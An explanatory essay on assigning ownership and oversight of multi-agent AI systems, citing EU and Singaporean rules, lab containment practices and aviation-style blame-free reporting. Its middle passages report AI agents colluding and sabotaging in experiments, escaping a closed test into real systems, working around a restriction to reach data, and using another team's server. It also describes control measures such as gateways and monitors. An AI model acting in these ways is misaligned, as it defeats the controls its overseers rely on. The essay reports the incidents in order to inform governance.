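Article 26 of the EU's AI Act requires organizations that use high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor each system, suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a serious enough risk, and keep its logs for at least six months. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit assessment.

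Requiring overseers to have authority as well as training is sensible because it rules out owners in name only. But a refund agent probably isn't high-risk under the Act, so the requirement wouldn't apply to it. Article 26 also treats the use of each system separately, so a firm could appoint a capable overseer for every system and still have nobody monitoring the interactions between them.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, sets out who does what in more detail. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to divide responsibility for severe, large-scale risks into four jobs: overseeing how the company manages the risks, owning particular risks, supporting and monitoring that work, and providing independent assurance. The code is voluntary and covers developers of the most advanced models, so the retailer couldn't sign it. The same division would still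 suit the retailer's refunds fairly well. The process owner would manage the risk, the platform team would monitor it, and internal audit would test whether both do their jobs.

Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, which its Infocomm Media Development Authority launched in January 2026, is voluntary too but addresses ordinary firms. It advises them to limit what agents can access, decide when a person must approve an action, and divide responsibility among leaders, product teams, security staff and users. A firm with 12 product teams would still have to decide which team oversees an interaction between two teams' agents.

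### What AI laboratories do

AI companies run more agents than almost anyone, so their practices may show what other firms will need. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes an experiment at Anthropic in which 1,000 agents wrote a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. One lead agent split the work among 999 helpers.

A thousand agents make 499,500 possible pairs. Anthropic didn't need to watch each pair, because every agent ran in its own isolated environment with no internet access and could reach the outside only through one gateway. The agents shared work through a database and a code repository behind that gateway. Software checked each command and file edit before it ran, and a separate monitor later reviewed everything the agents had done.

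The retailer could copy the gateway. If all calls between teams' agents had to pass through one, the platform team could log every call and block any of them there. But an outage at the gateway could stop every process at once.

The rest of the experiment is less like a firm. All 1,000 agents worked for the same people toward one goal, while the retailer's teams have different goals and bosses. The agents' work was also unusually easy to check because software can verify a formal proof, whereas no program can verify that all the retailer's refunds were right. Martin calls it a toy experiment, and a single successful run is little evidence of how often the controls would fail.

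Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) says the company's developers now routinely give Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which the company would have rejected outright a year earlier. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports coordination failures, collusion and sabotage in experiments on groups of Claude agents, and suggests that harmless quirks in single agents could add up to bad outcomes.

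In three of Anthropic's own incidents, Claude models that were supposed to be in a closed test reached real computer systems because another company's test environment was misconfigured. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents partly to a failure of operational security and partly to the models' behavior. Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Live-System Tests*, reported that Anthropic responded with real-time monitoring, stronger isolation and stricter controls on training. These measures are mostly technical and don't show who at either company was responsible for checking that the test was closed.

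AI companies name people or groups in their safety frameworks, the policies that govern how they develop and release powerful models. Anthropic's names a Responsible Scaling Officer to make sure the company follows the policy. Under OpenAI's framework of April 2025, a Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leaders decide, and a committee of the board oversees them. These roles make it clearer who answers for releasing a model, but they were not designed to settle which engineer should act when one internal team's agents start using another team's server. This happened at OpenAI while its framework was in place.

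Laboratories also publish some of their failures. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website or worked around a restriction to reach data. The company said the cases had minimal real-world impact. It plans to publish more such reports between its regular risk reports, which appear every three to six months. Other firms can learn from these accounts of failures, but Anthropic chooses what to include.

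### One owner, several owners and blame

A single owner can't leave a problem for somebody else to handle. But someone who works 40 hours a week is at work for only 24% of the week, and the duplicate refunds happened outside those hours. A single owner can also fall ill, quit, or be wrong with nobody to object.

Sharing a job among several people solves those problems, but people again wait for one another to act. A rota can avoid both. The refund process might have four owners who all understand it, with exactly one on duty at any time and a written handover between shifts. The UK regime is similarly cautious about sharing. Banks normally give each main responsibility to one senior manager, and if two people share one, for instance in a job share, each answers for all of it.

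Even with a rota, the owner may not learn what other people have noticed. Suppose the data engineer realizes on Saturday that the fuller lookup is causing double payments. If the firm usually punishes mistakes, the engineer might quietly reverse the change and hope nobody connects it to the double payments. The duplicates would stop, but finance wouldn't know which payments to recover, and other agents that rely on the tool might have the same fault.

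Aviation has dealt with this by protecting people who report their mistakes. Since 1976 NASA has collected confidential reports from pilots and others on behalf of the US aviation regulator. The regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reports it within ten days, but not for crimes or accidents. Denmark passed a law in 2001 that protected reports by aviation staff. Peter Norbjerg of Naviair, the country's air traffic control company, later wrote that the company received 980 reports in the first year, up from 15 the year before.

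Danish controllers can't have become 65 times more careless in a year, so most of these problems must previously have gone unreported. Whether the extra reports made flying safer depends on what Naviair did with them. Differences in willingness to report also make error counts hard to interpret. When the researcher Amy Edmondson compared hospital units in the 1990s, those with better teamwork had higher recorded rates of medication errors, probably because their staff were more willing to admit them. A firm that ranks its teams by reported agent faults could therefore punish the team that reports most honestly.

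A firm can name an owner and still have blame-free reporting, because the owner's duty is mainly to act and explain, and the firm can insist on that without punishing honest mistakes. It could reserve penalties for people who hide a fault, ignore a clear warning or knowingly bypass a safeguard, which would also reduce the risk of making the owner a scapegoat. The firm should not remove blame entirely, because an owner responsible for refunds who never looks at them should eventually lose the job.

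The UK regime has protected people who report problems as well as punished neglect. In 2018 regulators fined Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, a total of £642,430 after he tried to identify an anonymous whistleblower. But a manager's reaction to the last mistake probably affects an ordinary engineer's willingness to report more than a rule about chief executives does.

The retailer could test blame-free reporting by promising it to six of its 12 teams, chosen at random, and planting the same ten harmless faults in every team's agents. Because it would know how many faults it had planted, it could tell whether staff in the six teams were reporting a larger share of the faults they saw or just had more to report. Twelve teams are too few to detect a small effect, but even a change a tenth as large as Naviair's would be easy to detect.
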